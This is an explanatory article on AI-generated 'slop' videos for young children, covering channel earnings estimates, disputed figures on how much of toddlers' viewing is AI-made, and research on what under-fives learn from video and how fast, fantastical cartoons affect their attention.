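Estimates of what whole channels earn are not much better. The best known come from the *AI Slop Report* by Kapwing, a company that makes video-editing software. Its researchers looked through the 100 top trending channels in every country in October 2025. Of those 15,000 channels, 278 posted AI slop and had 63 billion views in total, according to The Daily Dot's *Make it stop*. Villpress puts their combined income at roughly $117 million a year. The 278 include channels of all kinds, such as one that shows Jesus competing with Satan in quizzes, so the income figure is not for children's video alone.

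Kapwing estimated earnings without seeing any channel's accounts. It used the middle of the ranges given by Social Blade, a site that multiplies a channel's yearly views by a typical rate per thousand. The total of $117 million for 63 billion views works out to about $1.86 per thousand. That rate is an assumption, and the real one is likely to vary a good deal with the viewer's country and the length of the video. Kapwing also didn't know which channels were receiving advertising income, so the total is too high if many weren't. But the total also leaves out sponsorship, sales and every channel too small for a national top 100, which would include Jo Jo Funland.

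Fairplay's letter says that the most-watched slop channels "targeting kids" have earned over $4.25 million annually. The letter links to Kapwing, which gives $4,251,500 as its estimate for a single channel, India's Bandar Apna Dost. That channel features a realistic monkey in comic and dramatic human situations, and Kapwing does not describe it as a children's channel. Gioino then reported the number as Fairplay's finding. The figure is not evidence of what slop channels for young children earn, together or individually.

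### Why one hit can pay for a thousand failures

A worked example gives a better idea of the business, as long as the assumptions are clear. Suppose that a thousand views earn $2, the middle of the range for children's videos. Suppose also that a maker values a day's work and software at $50 and uploads 50 videos, so each one costs $1. The number of views a video needs to break even is its cost divided by the income per view:

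$1 ÷ $0.002 = 500 views

Most of the videos on a channel like Jo Jo Funland would probably lose money. Engelbrecht counted 7,770 videos and 3.1 million views there by 20 January 2026, an average of about 400 views per video. At $2 per thousand views, an average video would have earned 80 cents, 20 cents less than it cost.

If 999 videos in a batch of 1,000 get 400 views each, they earn about $799, while the whole batch costs $1,000 to make. To break even, the remaining video has to earn about $201, which takes roughly 100,000 views. Some videos get far more. "Baby Anna and Dinosaur at the Window", in which dinosaurs dressed as the Joker and Captain America chase a baby, got nearly 21 million views in two weeks. If it carried advertisements at the assumed rate, it earned about $42,000, enough to make another 42,000 videos.

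The cost per video matters more than anything else in this calculation:

| Assumed cost per video | Views needed to break even | Views one hit needs to cover a batch with 999 failures |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 500 | about 100,000 |
| $10 | 5,000 | about 4.6 million |
| $5,000 | 2.5 million | about 2.5 billion |

Someone who spends $5,000 on each animation cannot afford to make 999 bad ones, so they have to try to make every video good enough to find an audience. A maker who spends $1 per video can use the recommender to find out which ones hold children's attention, and has little reason to improve the rest. The strategy can also survive much lower advertising rates. At 10 cents per thousand views, the hit would need about 9.6 million views, less than half of what the dinosaur video got.

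The typical maker may not get rich, because most never have such a hit. Engelbrecht listed three other channels that opened in the same month as Jo Jo Funland. Together, the four had posted about 23,000 videos and received about 7.6 million views, so none of their videos can have come close to 21 million views. At $2 per thousand views, they would have earned about $15,000, or 65 cents a video. They would have lost money if each video cost $1 to make, and made a small profit if each cost 50 cents.

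YouTube told Gizmodo that mass-producing low-quality videos "is not a viable business strategy" on its service. That may well be true for these four channels, but people still try because each attempt is cheap and the successes are easy to see.

Teaching people to make these videos may be a safer way to earn money than making them. Tutorials are for adults, so their advertisements can be personalised. The tutorial that promised to create millionaires would have earned about $3,350 at $10 per thousand views, the middle of the range for adults' videos. That is more than half of what Jo Jo Funland's first 7,770 videos combined would have earned at the children's rate.

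## How much of what young children are shown is AI-generated?

Nobody has published a reliable figure. Campaigners and journalists quote percentages from 21% to almost 60%, but these come from adults who scrolled through a feed or a hashtag page and counted the AI-generated videos. Their counts show that AI video is common on YouTube and TikTok, but not how much of it young children watch.

### Uploads, recommendations, views and minutes

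An "AI share" may mean the share of videos that creators upload, platforms recommend or children watch, or the share of children's viewing time. These can be very different. A channel like Jo Jo Funland, which posts dozens of videos a day but gets few views for most of them, raises the AI share of uploads much more than the AI share of viewing.

AI's share of viewing time also differs from its share of videos, because most AI clips are short. Suppose a toddler swipes through ten half-minute Shorts, four of them AI-generated, and then watches a 12-minute compilation made by human animators. AI accounts for 4 of the 11 videos, or 36%, but only 2 of the 17 minutes, or 12%.

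Three groups have counted AI videos: the New York Times, in Lajka's investigation *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*; the software company Kapwing; and the Brazilian researchers Mintz and Bozzi (2025), in *Slop for Kids*. Woods and colleagues and Common Sense Media studied what children watch, but their figures don't separate AI-generated videos from others.

| Source | What it counted | Quantity | Whose viewing? |
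|---|---|---|---|
| Lajka | AI videos among Shorts recommended after children's programmes | Recommendations | A reporter's |
| Kapwing, feed tests | AI videos among the first 500 on a new account | Recommendations | A researcher's |
| Kapwing, tag pages | AI videos featured under children's hashtags | A selection of uploads | Nobody's |
| Mintz and Bozzi | AI videos among search results | A selection of uploads | Nobody's |
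| Woods and colleagues | All videos in recent viewing histories | Views | Two-year-olds' |
| Common Sense Media | All short videos | Minutes | Children's, up to age eight |

### One session after "Wheels on the Bus"

For the investigation, published in February 2026, Lajka used a private browser, which gave YouTube no viewing history to base recommendations on. Over several weeks, at different times of day, the Times played videos from popular children's channels such as CoComelon, Bluey and Ms. Rachel, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. It reviewed more than 1,000 videos.

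The well-known figure comes from one of those sessions, in which more than 40% of the videos after CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus" appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. Lajka gives no percentage for the other sessions or for all 1,000 videos, and does not explain the choice of this session.

A single session can have a high share of AI-generated videos by chance. The AI clips lasted about 30 seconds at most, so a 15-minute session might contain about 30 videos, and 33 sessions would contain roughly 1,000. If a quarter of all recommended videos were AI-generated, and each video were an independent draw, there would be about an even chance that at least one of the 33 sessions was more than 40% AI-generated. The real number of sessions may have been quite different, but the calculation shows why one session's share can't be taken as the average.

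There is some sign that the session wasn't unusual. In *YouTube Filling With Horrifying AI Slop for Children*, Landymore reports that Lajka told the podcast *Hard Fork* that watching Ms. Rachel and Bluey had not brought up many similar videos. Landymore kept the detail about the 15-minute session, but concluded that the algorithm turned to AI "seemingly by default".

Other people then presented this result, which came from one session after one video, as a general rate. Fairplay's *YouTube* (2026), the press release for its open letter, reported AI content in "40% of the recommended videos that followed popular preschool shows". Fairplay's Rachel Franz repeated this at the Brookings Institution webinar in July and said that AI slop was becoming "a default viewing experience".

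Gioino also applied the finding to a different app, writing that the Times had found such videos "embedded throughout YouTube Kids". The Times mainly studied Shorts, which YouTube Kids doesn't include, though Lajka did write that such videos were easy to find in the Kids app. YouTube told Gioino that it limits AI-generated content in YouTube Kids to a small set of high-quality channels. Neither the Times nor YouTube gave a percentage for the app.

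### Kapwing's new accounts

In October 2025 Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and classified 104 of the first 500 Shorts it received, or 20.8%, as AI-generated. It repeated the exercise on TikTok in May 2026 for *The TikTok AI Slop Report* and classified 294 of 500 videos, or 59%, as AI slop.

The usual way to express the uncertainty in a sample is a 95% interval. For the YouTube test, it is:

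0.208 ± 1.96 × √(0.208 × 0.792 ÷ 500) = 0.208 ± 0.036

That gives a range of about 17% to 24%. But the formula assumes that each video is an independent draw, and a recommender chooses videos partly by how the viewer responded to earlier ones. Kapwing's results suggest the draws were not independent, since the first 16 Shorts included no AI slop. If every video had an independent 20.8% chance of being AI-generated, a new account would start that way only about one time in 42.

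A more serious problem is that all 500 videos came from one account. The formula accounts for chance in which videos an account receives, but not for differences between accounts. If the AI share varies from account to account with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the range widens to about 1% to 41%, and scrolling through 5,000 videos on the same account would hardly narrow it. Fifty accounts with ten videos each, also 500 in total, would give a range of about 16% to 25%. The 10 points are an assumption, because a test of one account cannot show how much accounts vary.

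Kapwing's 21% came from an account that had no viewing history and wasn't started on a children's video. A toddler usually watches on a parent's account, with the parent's history and perhaps hundreds of nursery rhymes behind it. The figure could be too high or too low for a two-year-old, but Fairplay presented it as the share of Shorts recommended to "all new users".

Kapwing's claim that TikTok has nearly three times as much slop as YouTube is also shaky. The tests were seven months apart, and Kapwing was inconsistent about what it had counted. In its YouTube report, it defines slop as careless, low-quality content but describes the 104 videos only as "AI-generated". In its TikTok report, it calls those YouTube videos "AI brainrot". On TikTok, it counted anything with obvious AI visuals, plus low-quality compilations with AI scripts and voices.

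### TikTok's children's hashtags

Kapwing also checked 2,000 videos that TikTok featured on the pages for children's hashtags, and classed 1,147 of them (57.4%) as AI slop. Viewers reach these pages by searching for a hashtag or tapping on it, which few children under five would do on purpose. The figure therefore doesn't measure what appears in young children's feeds, although Kapwing describes it as a share of the videos "served to" children.

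The result also depends heavily on the choice of tags. Slop made up 97 of the 100 videos under #cartoonkids but only about one in ten under #babytok. Creators can also influence what appears under a tag. Under #preschoollearning, Kapwing found a cookie-counting lesson that used *Sesame Street* characters and numbers that didn't match the cookies. Its caption was stuffed with dozens of keywords and hashtags.

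The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* points out that Kapwing has a commercial interest in human-made content and that its classifications were subjective, but argues that the exact definition of slop hardly matters when 97 of 100 videos are AI-generated. That is fair for #cartoonkids, where a parent looking for a cartoon would find little else, but it doesn't help establish what children see in their feeds.

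The headline of The News International's *60% of TikTok's feed is now AI slop, report finds* (2026) goes further by applying the result from one new account to the whole service. TikTok is also much less important than YouTube for very young children, as the Pew figures show.

### What a search for AI videos finds

Mintz and Bozzi, at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, searched YouTube in English and Portuguese for videos uploaded between 2022 and 2024 that mentioned both AI and children. They found 9,277 English and 7,624 Portuguese videos, most of them irrelevant. They narrowed these down using the Made for Kids label, YouTube's categories and a minimum number of views, which left 382 English and 140 Portuguese videos. Both researchers then watched the videos independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

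The researchers classed 194 of the English videos (51% of the final sample) and 34 of the Portuguese ones (24%) as AI-generated. These percentages don't measure how common AI-generated videos are on children's YouTube as a whole, because the search looked for videos that mentioned AI. It would also miss videos whose creators used AI without mentioning it, which the researchers say is common.

Most of the videos set nursery rhymes or lullabies to AI visuals. Others adapted stories, taught the alphabet or astronomy, or gave religious lessons to Christian or Muslim children. One group turned cartoon characters into photorealistic children.

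The median video had only about 2,500 views, and the typical AI upload probably had fewer, because the researchers had already discarded the least-watched videos. One Portuguese nursery rhyme, "Boi da cara preta", had 39 million views, about 15,600 times the median. The number of uploads is therefore a poor measure of what children watch. AI-generated videos could make up a large or small share of views, depending on whether a few hits like this one are AI-generated.

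TikTok reported that it had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, according to Kapwing. That figure covers videos for all ages, and it can't be turned into a percentage without the total number of videos on TikTok.

### Deciding what counts

Some of the videos in the Brazilian study were entirely AI-generated, while others were ordinary animations with AI backgrounds. Mintz and Bozzi concluded that AI use is a matter of degree and that any classification would be partly subjective. They suggested choosing a definition to suit the concern. For example, someone worried about false lessons might ignore an AI background, while someone worried about illustrators' jobs would count it.

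Labels aren't enough to identify AI-generated videos, because YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI content but not animation, which covers much of what toddlers watch. The Times found that creators often failed to disclose AI content even when disclosure was required. Its reviewers also looked for visual errors and used an AI detector, but Lajka doesn't name the detector or give its error rate.

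Error rates can change the answer a great deal. Reviewers miss some AI videos and wrongly flag some human-made ones. If both rates are known, the true share is:

(share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If Kapwing's reviewers recognised 80% of AI videos and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, the true share behind their 20.8% figure would be about 15%. If they recognised only 60% but wrongly flagged just 2%, it would be about 32%. As video models improve, reviewers who look for extra fingers and garbled letters will miss more AI videos, so their counts could fall while the true share rises.

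According to Gioino, Fairplay's coalition argues that adults identify AI content correctly only about half the time. Adults probably do better with these videos, because many of the clips have obvious mistakes. If they did no better, the counts in Fairplay's own letter would be close to guesswork.

### Viewing histories

No published study appears to have counted AI videos in the viewing histories of very young children. Woods and colleagues came closest. They asked parents for links to the last ten videos their two-year-old had watched, and obtained 1,032 different videos from 158 children between 2022 and 2024. But they did not record which videos were AI-generated or study short videos separately, and they could not tell how much of each video a child had watched. The sample also leaves out children who used only YouTube Kids, because the app offered no viewing history until February 2025.

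Three-quarters of the videos lasted at least three and a half minutes, longer than any Short can be, so Shorts made up at most a quarter of the sample. The Shorts feed, which the Times and Kapwing tested, was a small part of these toddlers' viewing, though its share may have grown since.

Radesky, the study's senior author, said at the Brookings Institution webinar that her lab had begun to notice nonsensical AI videos among the links parents sent. The lab had not yet analysed whether children in lower-income families watch more of them, but she thought it highly likely.

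The time young children spend watching AI-generated video can only be estimated roughly. Radesky's *How the Attention Economy Impacts Young Children* cites Common Sense Media's estimate that children up to eight watched an average of 14 minutes of short video a day, up from one minute in early 2020. Their total screen time was about two and a half hours. If 40% of the short video were AI-generated, children would watch about 6 minutes of it a day, or 4% of their screen time. At 21%, they would watch about 3 minutes. But these averages include older children and children who watch no short video, so a toddler who scrolls through Shorts every evening could see far more. The estimates also leave out longer AI videos, and the survey predates many current video tools.

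### An audit that would settle it

Researchers could answer the question by recruiting a random sample of several hundred families with children under five, including the poorer and non-English-speaking households that Woods and colleagues mostly missed. With the parents' consent, software would record two weeks of viewing on whichever account the child normally uses. It would log every video the platform offered, which ones played and for how long, and whether the child, an adult or autoplay started them. Researchers could then calculate the AI share of recommendations, views and minutes separately, and how much each share varies from child to child.

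Two people would code each video without seeing the channel's name, rating the amount of AI separately from the quality. They would also code videos whose origin is known, to measure their error rates. For harmful content they could borrow from *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (2026), which sorts the risks in children's AI videos into 6 categories and 26 narrower types. That project tested an automated reviewer on videos from real platforms and was not designed to measure how common each risk is.

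Test accounts can separate the recommender's effect from the child's, which family logs can't fully do because a child who stares at AI clips may receive more of them. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025) used data from 396 profiles on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, set up in 2023 to study what the services recommended to children and teenagers. The profiles supplied an average of 20 links each, which is a much better design than collecting 500 videos from one account. A version for toddlers could start every profile on the same nursery rhyme, then have some linger on AI videos and others swipe past them. Researchers running it would need to save the videos immediately, since about 4% of the short videos in the 2023 data were unavailable by October 2023.

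YouTube could answer part of the question more cheaply by picking 2,000 minutes at random from a month of viewing on Made for Kids videos and letting outside researchers check whether the videos they came from were AI-generated. If about a fifth were, the estimate would be accurate to within about 2 percentage points, apart from classification errors. But about a quarter of the videos watched by toddlers in Woods and colleagues' study had no Made for Kids label, and only the family logs would include those.

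## What can a child under five learn from a video?

Babies learn very little from video, even when it is accurate and well made. Two-year-olds can copy simple actions from a screen. From about three, children can pick up words, letter sounds and ways of solving problems from a good programme. But at every age up to six, children usually learn less from a video than from the same lesson in person. Developmental psychologists call this gap the video deficit.

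### Mandarin for nine-month-olds

Young babies can hear the difference between similar speech sounds in any language. Between 6 and 12 months, they lose much of this ability for languages they don't hear. *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether a few hours of Mandarin could reverse the loss in American nine-month-olds. The babies came to 12 sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks. A Mandarin speaker sat about a metre away, read from picture books, played with toys, made eye contact and used each baby's name. A control group had the same sessions in English.

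Afterwards the researchers played one Mandarin consonant over and over. When it changed to a similar one, a baby who turned to look saw a toy bear bang a drum. Guessing would give a score of 50%. The Mandarin group scored 65.7% and the English group 56.7%. After five hours of Mandarin, the American babies in the Mandarin group did about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives.

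The researchers then filmed the same speakers with the same books and toys, from a baby's point of view. A new group of nine-month-olds watched these recordings on DVD for the same number of sessions, and another heard only the soundtrack. Neither group did better than the babies who had heard only English, even though both had heard about 50% more Mandarin syllables than the babies in the live sessions.

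The groups were small, with 10 to 15 babies finishing in each, and the researchers ran the live and DVD experiments separately instead of assigning babies at random. The babies also paid less attention to the DVD than to a person, which could explain some of the difference. But the babies who watched the DVD learned no more than those who only heard it, even though they were much more attentive.

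### DVDs at home

Laboratories are unfamiliar places for children to watch television, so it matters that a study in family homes had a similar result. In *Do Babies Learn From Baby Media?*, DeLoache and colleagues (2010) had children aged 12 to 18 months watch a popular vocabulary DVD several times a week for four weeks. These children learned no more of its words than children who never saw it. The children who learned most had no DVD, but their parents tried to teach them the same words during everyday activities. Parents who liked the DVD tended to overestimate what their child had learned from it, which is a reason to be careful with parents' reports that a video is educational.

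Reading products have done no better. *Can Babies Learn to Read?* randomly assigned 117 babies aged 9 to 18 months either to carry on as usual or to use a best-selling reading programme daily for seven months. The programme included flashcards and word books as well as DVDs. According to PsyPost's *Don't believe the hype* (2014), the programme did not teach the babies to read.

### How big is the deficit?

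Strouse and Samson (2021), in *Learning from video*, combined 122 comparisons between video and face-to-face teaching, from 59 reports on children up to six. The langcog database, which hosts their data, counts 3,004 participants. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, so that they could compare tests with different scales:

deficit = (average score after live teaching − average score after video) ÷ standard deviation

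On average, children taught by video scored about half a standard deviation lower than children taught in person. In *How Can Video Lessons Affect Learning for the Youngest Students?*, Sparks (2020) translates this into percentiles. If the typical child taught by video scored at the 50th percentile, the typical child taught in person would score at the 69th. The gap is substantial, but the groups overlap a good deal. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen child taught in person would outscore a randomly chosen child taught by video about 64% of the time.

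The deficit in learning from video shrinks with age. Above age three it is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so a child taught in person would outperform one taught by video about 57% of the time. Both figures may be too high. Strouse and Samson found signs of publication bias, which arises when researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no difference, and they doubted the quality of some studies.

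Young children can learn from video, but "they don't learn as efficiently", Strouse told Sparks. They may need more repetition, or an adult in the room. People often take the deficit to mean that young children can't learn from video at all, which Strouse called a misinterpretation.

### Why a screen is harder to learn from

One explanation is that the child has to transfer what they saw on a flat screen to solid objects. A picture of a toy has less depth and detail than the toy, and small changes between the original scene and the test easily disrupt babies' memories. The child also has to understand that the picture stands for something real. This may be why Strouse and Samson found the largest deficits in object-retrieval tasks, where a child watches someone hide a toy and then has to find it. Difficulty with transfer persists past the second birthday. In *Do semantic contextual cues facilitate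 transfer learning from video in toddlers?*, Zimmermann, Moser and colleagues (2015) showed children aged two and two and a half how to assemble a three-piece puzzle of a fish or a boat. Those who saw it on video did worse than those who saw it live.

Memory also limits what babies get from a video. Hermesch, Seehagen and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep and Selective Memory Consolidation in Infants*, compared 68 children who watched a woman assemble two toys in person with 69 who watched it on video. Each toy took three actions, such as raising a wooden rabbit's ears and putting a carrot in its mouth. A day later the children got the toys themselves. A third group had seen no demonstration, to show how many of the actions children would perform by chance. The averages, out of three, were:

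| Age | No demonstration | Video | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 24 months | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

At 15 months, the children who had watched the video did not do reliably better than those who had seen nothing. Other children of the same age copied the actions when they got the toys straight after the video, so the first group had learned the actions but forgotten them by the next day. The two-year-olds did remember, and their gain from the video was about 60% of the gain from the live demonstration. That figure slightly overstates how well the video worked, because many children in the live group had nearly perfect scores and could hardly have done better. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers ran the video experiment first, over video calls during the pandemic.

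The other main explanation is that babies learn socially, from people who respond to them, and a recorded person cannot notice that the baby has looked away. Kuhl and colleagues favoured this explanation. In their live sessions, the babies could follow the speaker's gaze to the toy the speaker was naming.

Live video should remove the deficit if the missing response is its only cause. Strouse and Samson found no difference between live and recorded video, but in many early studies of live video, the person on screen could not see or react to the child. Strouse thinks the question of video chat is still open. *Let's Chat*, an experiment on toddlers' word learning, tested on-screen responsiveness more directly and found that it was not enough on its own. Researchers now mostly think the deficit has several causes that work together.

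### When video does teach

The evidence is much more encouraging for preschoolers. *Let's Chat* summarises decades of research on *Sesame Street*, which began in the late 1960s as an attempt to teach school skills to children from poorer families. Viewers were better prepared for school than non-viewers, preschoolers' vocabulary grew after they watched it, and early viewing was associated with better school results as late as adolescence. The last link may not be causal, because parents who put on *Sesame Street* may also have done other things that helped.

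*Getting a Read on Ready To Learn Media* (Hurwitz, 2019) combined 45 evaluations of programmes and games partly funded by the US Department of Education. The evaluations covered 24,624 children aged two to eight, so some were older than five. Children who used the programmes and games gained about a month and a half of literacy learning beyond normal growth, mainly in vocabulary and the sounds of words. Researchers under contract to the producers led about two-thirds of the evaluations, according to Hurwitz's 2018 article for the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, *20+ Years of Research Shows Ready To Learn Media Improves Young Children's Literacy*.

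Children can also learn words from video without an adult's help. A meta-analysis summarised by EdCentral covered 63 studies of vocabulary learning from screens, in children with an average age of about three years and four months. It excluded studies in which an adult helped. In the experiments, television and video raised vocabulary by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 for e-books. *Exposure to Language in Video and its Impact on Linguistic Development*, a review covering ages 3 to 11, includes experiments in which some children watched a video and others watched the same video with the target words cut out. Those who saw the uncut version knew more of the words afterwards.

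Successful programmes have several features in common, although researchers have tested some of these much more thoroughly than others.

There is good evidence that repetition helps young children learn from video. *When Seeing Is Better than Doing* describes an experiment with *Blue's Clues*, a preschool programme about solving puzzles. After one viewing, children aged three to five could use a strategy from the episode on a problem that looked like the one on screen. They could use it on a problem that looked different only after seeing the same episode five times. A child who demands the same episode every day may therefore be learning more from it than adults expect.

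Experts told the New York Times, in the investigation reprinted by The Star, that children benefit most from a story with a beginning, middle and end, characters they can become attached to, and scenes that relate to their own lives. Each episode of *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood* tells two short stories. Radesky told the Brookings Institution webinar that children use one of the show's songs to cope when their parents go out for the evening, because they have watched Daniel go through the same thing. This is a clinician's observation, not a trial result. Rachel Barr, a developmental psychologist at Georgetown University, told the Times that short videos usually move too fast for children under five and end before establishing any context or plot.

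When Daniel stops and waits for an answer, the programme imitates a conversation. The pause gives the viewer time to think, but Daniel can't hear the answer or respond to it. The way characters treat one another may matter too. In *Positive Peer Groups Support Preschoolers' Word Learning*, Breitfeld, Snoberger and Saffran (2026) used animated videos of a classroom to teach new words to 44 children aged three to five. They varied whether the cartoon classmates behaved well or badly, and found that a positive group supported learning.

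Hermesch and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 17 studies that found a small benefit when an adult took an active part in a child's use of digital media. *Reducing harm and promoting positive media use strategies*, a review of research on preschoolers, concludes that products like *Baby Einstein* can help only if the child watches repeatedly and a parent comments on what is happening, and it credits any gains more to the parent than to the video.

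The video deficit remains even when parents help. In *2-Year-Olds Learning From 2D Media With and Without Parental Support*, two-year-olds whose parents helped them with a tablet did better than those who watched passively. They still did clearly worse than children who had seen a live demonstration, although the tablet showed each task three times and the live demonstrator only twice. Some kinds of help can reduce learning. When Hermesch and colleagues asked parents to read out remarks such as "Look, she has made something!" during one of the demonstrations, the 15-month-olds remembered less of it, perhaps because they had to follow the talk as well as the toy.

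*Sesame Street* and PBS Kids start by deciding what children should understand or be able to do after watching, rather than relying on a checklist of such features. Lowenstein, the former PBS Kids executive, said at the Brookings webinar that the team makes this decision before anyone writes a script, and that psychologists and teachers work with the writers as equal partners from the start. Unlike CoComelon's audience data, the tests on unfinished episodes then show whether children learned what the team intended.

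### Where the 5% figure comes from

Critics of children's YouTube often cite the claim that only about 5% of the videos young children watch have high educational value. The claim comes from *Young Kids and YouTube* (Radesky, Schaller and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the University of Michigan and Common Sense Media. According to Tubefilter (2020), 191 parents supplied 1,600 videos that their children had watched on main YouTube, or about eight per family. The children were up to eight years old.

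The researchers rated the videos with a system similar to the one Common Sense uses in its reviews for parents, according to The Japan Times (2020). Their criteria included educational content, violence, advertising and the range of people on screen. Michigan Medicine's *Young Kids' YouTube Viewing Dominated by Consumerism, Ads* reports that 27% of the videos were not appropriate for the child's age and 30% contained at least mild physical violence, some of it in videos of games such as *Fortnite*. Advertisements appeared on 95% of the videos. In one lesson about colours, a banner advertisement covered the word "blue" when the presenter Blippi pointed to it.

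Adults judged which videos in this study had "high educational value". Nobody tested the children, so they may have learned something from the other 95%. The sample also includes seven- and eight-year-olds, and the gaming videos they watch are weak evidence about toddlers. Woods and colleagues found a higher figure for two-year-olds, 16.7%, but they used different criteria, so the difference doesn't show that YouTube improved.

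The report, published in November 2020, shows that highly educational videos were already a small part of what children watched. Radesky said at the time that great content existed on YouTube but was "not rising to the top". The report can't show how educational AI videos are, because it appeared before anyone could make a cartoon by typing a prompt.

Even videos meant to teach often lack the features that help preschoolers learn. SRI Education, a research group, examined early literacy and maths videos on YouTube for children aged about four to six. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Can YouTube help kids learn?* (2024) reports that these videos used characters and plot less than educational television did.

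### Would a child learn the mistakes in an AI video?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether children under five learn false information from AI-generated videos, so any answer must be inferred from studies of other material.

Babies don't seem to be put off by an artificial face. In *A novel approach to exploring infant gaze patterns with AI-manipulated videos*, Viktorsson, Lundman and Astor (2025) showed babies aged 12 to 14 months films of women singing nursery rhymes and versions in which AI had changed the women's appearance. Babies who preferred to look at the eyes in the original also did so in the altered versions, with a correlation of 0.87. In a second test, an altered adult looked at one of two toys. When the babies looked at a toy, it was the same one nearly four times in five. One of the two AI tools may have drawn the babies' gaze slightly more to the eyes, but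 the evidence was mixed. The study didn't measure learning, and its results may not extend to fully generated characters, because the AI had kept a real woman's movements and voice.

Even children over five can't reliably identify AI content. Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, asked 37 children aged 6 to 10 whether texts and pictures came from a teacher or a "SmartBot". The children were right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing, while adults were right 59% of the time. The children did worst on faces, at 43%, because they tended to think the faces were real. Three-year-olds would probably do no better. But recognising that a video came from AI is different from recognising that it is wrong, since many AI videos show the alphabet in the correct order.

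Preschoolers have some defences against false information. Langer and colleagues cite research showing that children are generally sceptical of implausible claims and of people they have found unreliable. They also cite research showing that preschoolers consider a computer's past accuracy when deciding whether to trust it. In some studies, five- and six-year-olds preferred to ask a person for facts rather than the internet.

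These defences don't help a child who is still learning the alphabet to spot a wrong letter. Judging a source by its record is also hard in a feed that shows a different anonymous channel every half minute. The risk therefore depends on the kind of mistake.

A few garbled letters in a cartoon are unlikely to mislead a baby, since even seven months of daily lessons with correct letters didn't teach babies to read. Preschoolers do learn about words and sounds from video, so they are at more risk. But repetition probably helps them, because a misspelling in one song is unlikely to reappear in the next, while the correct spelling turns up in books, on signs and at nursery. A mistake in a favourite video that the child watches every day is more of a concern.

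When a video shows something impossible, such as a horse hatching from an egg, it competes with what the child sees in real life. A child who drops a cup every day has plenty of evidence about gravity. Children are more likely to form wrong ideas about things they have never encountered, such as volcanoes or whales.

A lifelike AI video of something that never happened may teach a child a false lesson better than a crude cartoon could, though nobody has tested this. The transfer explanation predicts that children learn more easily from a picture that closely resembles the real thing, and the *Blue's Clues* experiment showed that preschoolers apply a lesson more readily to a problem that looks familiar.

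The worst case is probably a dangerous action that a child can copy, such as walking in the road or putting whole grapes in their mouth. A day after seeing three actions on a tablet, the two-year-olds in Hermesch and colleagues' study repeated about two of them. A real person had shown them each toy three times with nothing else going on, and the researchers handed them the same toys afterward. A busy AI song gives a child much less help, but some actions can hurt a child who copies them only once.

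People arguably worry too much about false content. If babies learn almost nothing from an accurate DVD, they should also learn almost nothing from an inaccurate one. On this view, babies mostly lose time. In the study by DeLoache and colleagues, parents taught their children more words than the DVD did, without any special materials.

This argument is strong for children under about 18 months, especially for words and letters. It gets weaker from the age of two, as children become better at learning from a screen, and it doesn't work for a four-year-old, who can learn from *Sesame Street* and would also learn from a video that is wrong. How much time a child loses also depends on what they would otherwise be doing. A parent who puts on a video to make dinner wasn't about to spend that time teaching vocabulary, and the baby might have spent it banging a saucepan.

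## Do these videos harm young children's development?

No published study appears to have tested whether AI-generated videos harm very young children. The closest evidence comes from experiments with ordinary cartoons, which found that young children tend to do worse on tests of attention and self-control straight after watching a cartoon full of impossible events. Nobody knows whether this leads to lasting harm. Many studies have also examined viewing time. Children who spend more time with screens tend to have weaker language skills, but their families' circumstances may explain part of the difference.

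### Nine minutes of SpongeBob

The best-known experiment predates AI slop by more than ten years. In *The Immediate Impact of Different Types of Television*, Lillard and Peterson (2011) randomly assigned 60 four-year-olds to three groups of 20. One group watched nine minutes of *SpongeBob SquarePants*, another watched nine minutes of *Caillou*, a realistic cartoon about a preschool-aged boy, and the third drew with crayons and markers. The scene changed completely every 11 seconds on average in *SpongeBob* and every 34 seconds in *Caillou*.

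The children then took four tests of executive function. They moved two disks between pegs while following set rules. They had to touch their toes when an adult said "touch your head", and their head when the adult said "touch your toes". They were left alone with some snacks and could either ring a bell to have two straight away or wait up to five and a half minutes to have ten. Finally, they repeated strings of numbers backwards.

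| Test | SpongeBob | Caillou | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who solved the disk puzzle | 3 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Average score for touching the right body part | 19.7 | 33.2 | 30.6 |
| Average wait for the snacks | 146 seconds | 257 seconds | 242 seconds |
| Average score for numbers backwards, out of 15 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

The SpongeBob group waited less time for the snacks than the other two groups. On a combined score for the other three tests, they did clearly worse than the children who had been drawing, but the difference from the Caillou group was borderline. The groups barely differed on the number test.

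Half of the children had a tester who didn't know what they had watched, and their results were no different from the other children's, so the testers' expectations probably didn't produce the effect. But the researchers did not test the children before the cartoons, so their only evidence that the groups started out equal was the parents' ratings of attention. The effect may also be smaller than the measured gap in waiting time between the two cartoon groups, which was about 0.8 standard deviations, because with only 20 children in a group, only a large difference would stand out from chance.

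### Pace or fantasy?

*SpongeBob* is fast and full of impossible events. Lillard and Peterson suspected that both features mattered, but their experiment couldn't separate them. Lillard, Drell and colleagues (2015) tried to separate them in three further experiments, reported in *Further Examination of the Immediate Impact of Television on Children’s Executive Function*.

In one experiment with 160 children aged four and six, those who watched one of two fast, fantastical cartoons scored lower than those who watched a slow, realistic one or played. A second experiment compared *SpongeBob* with *Martha Speaks*, a fast, fantastical cartoon that is meant to be educational. Four-year-olds did as badly after *Martha Speaks* as after *SpongeBob*, and worse than children who read a book based on *Martha Speaks*.

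In the third experiment, 80 four-year-olds each watched one of four cartoons, which were fast and fantastical, fast and realistic, slow and fantastical, or slow and realistic. Scores fell after both fantastical cartoons, and pace made no difference.

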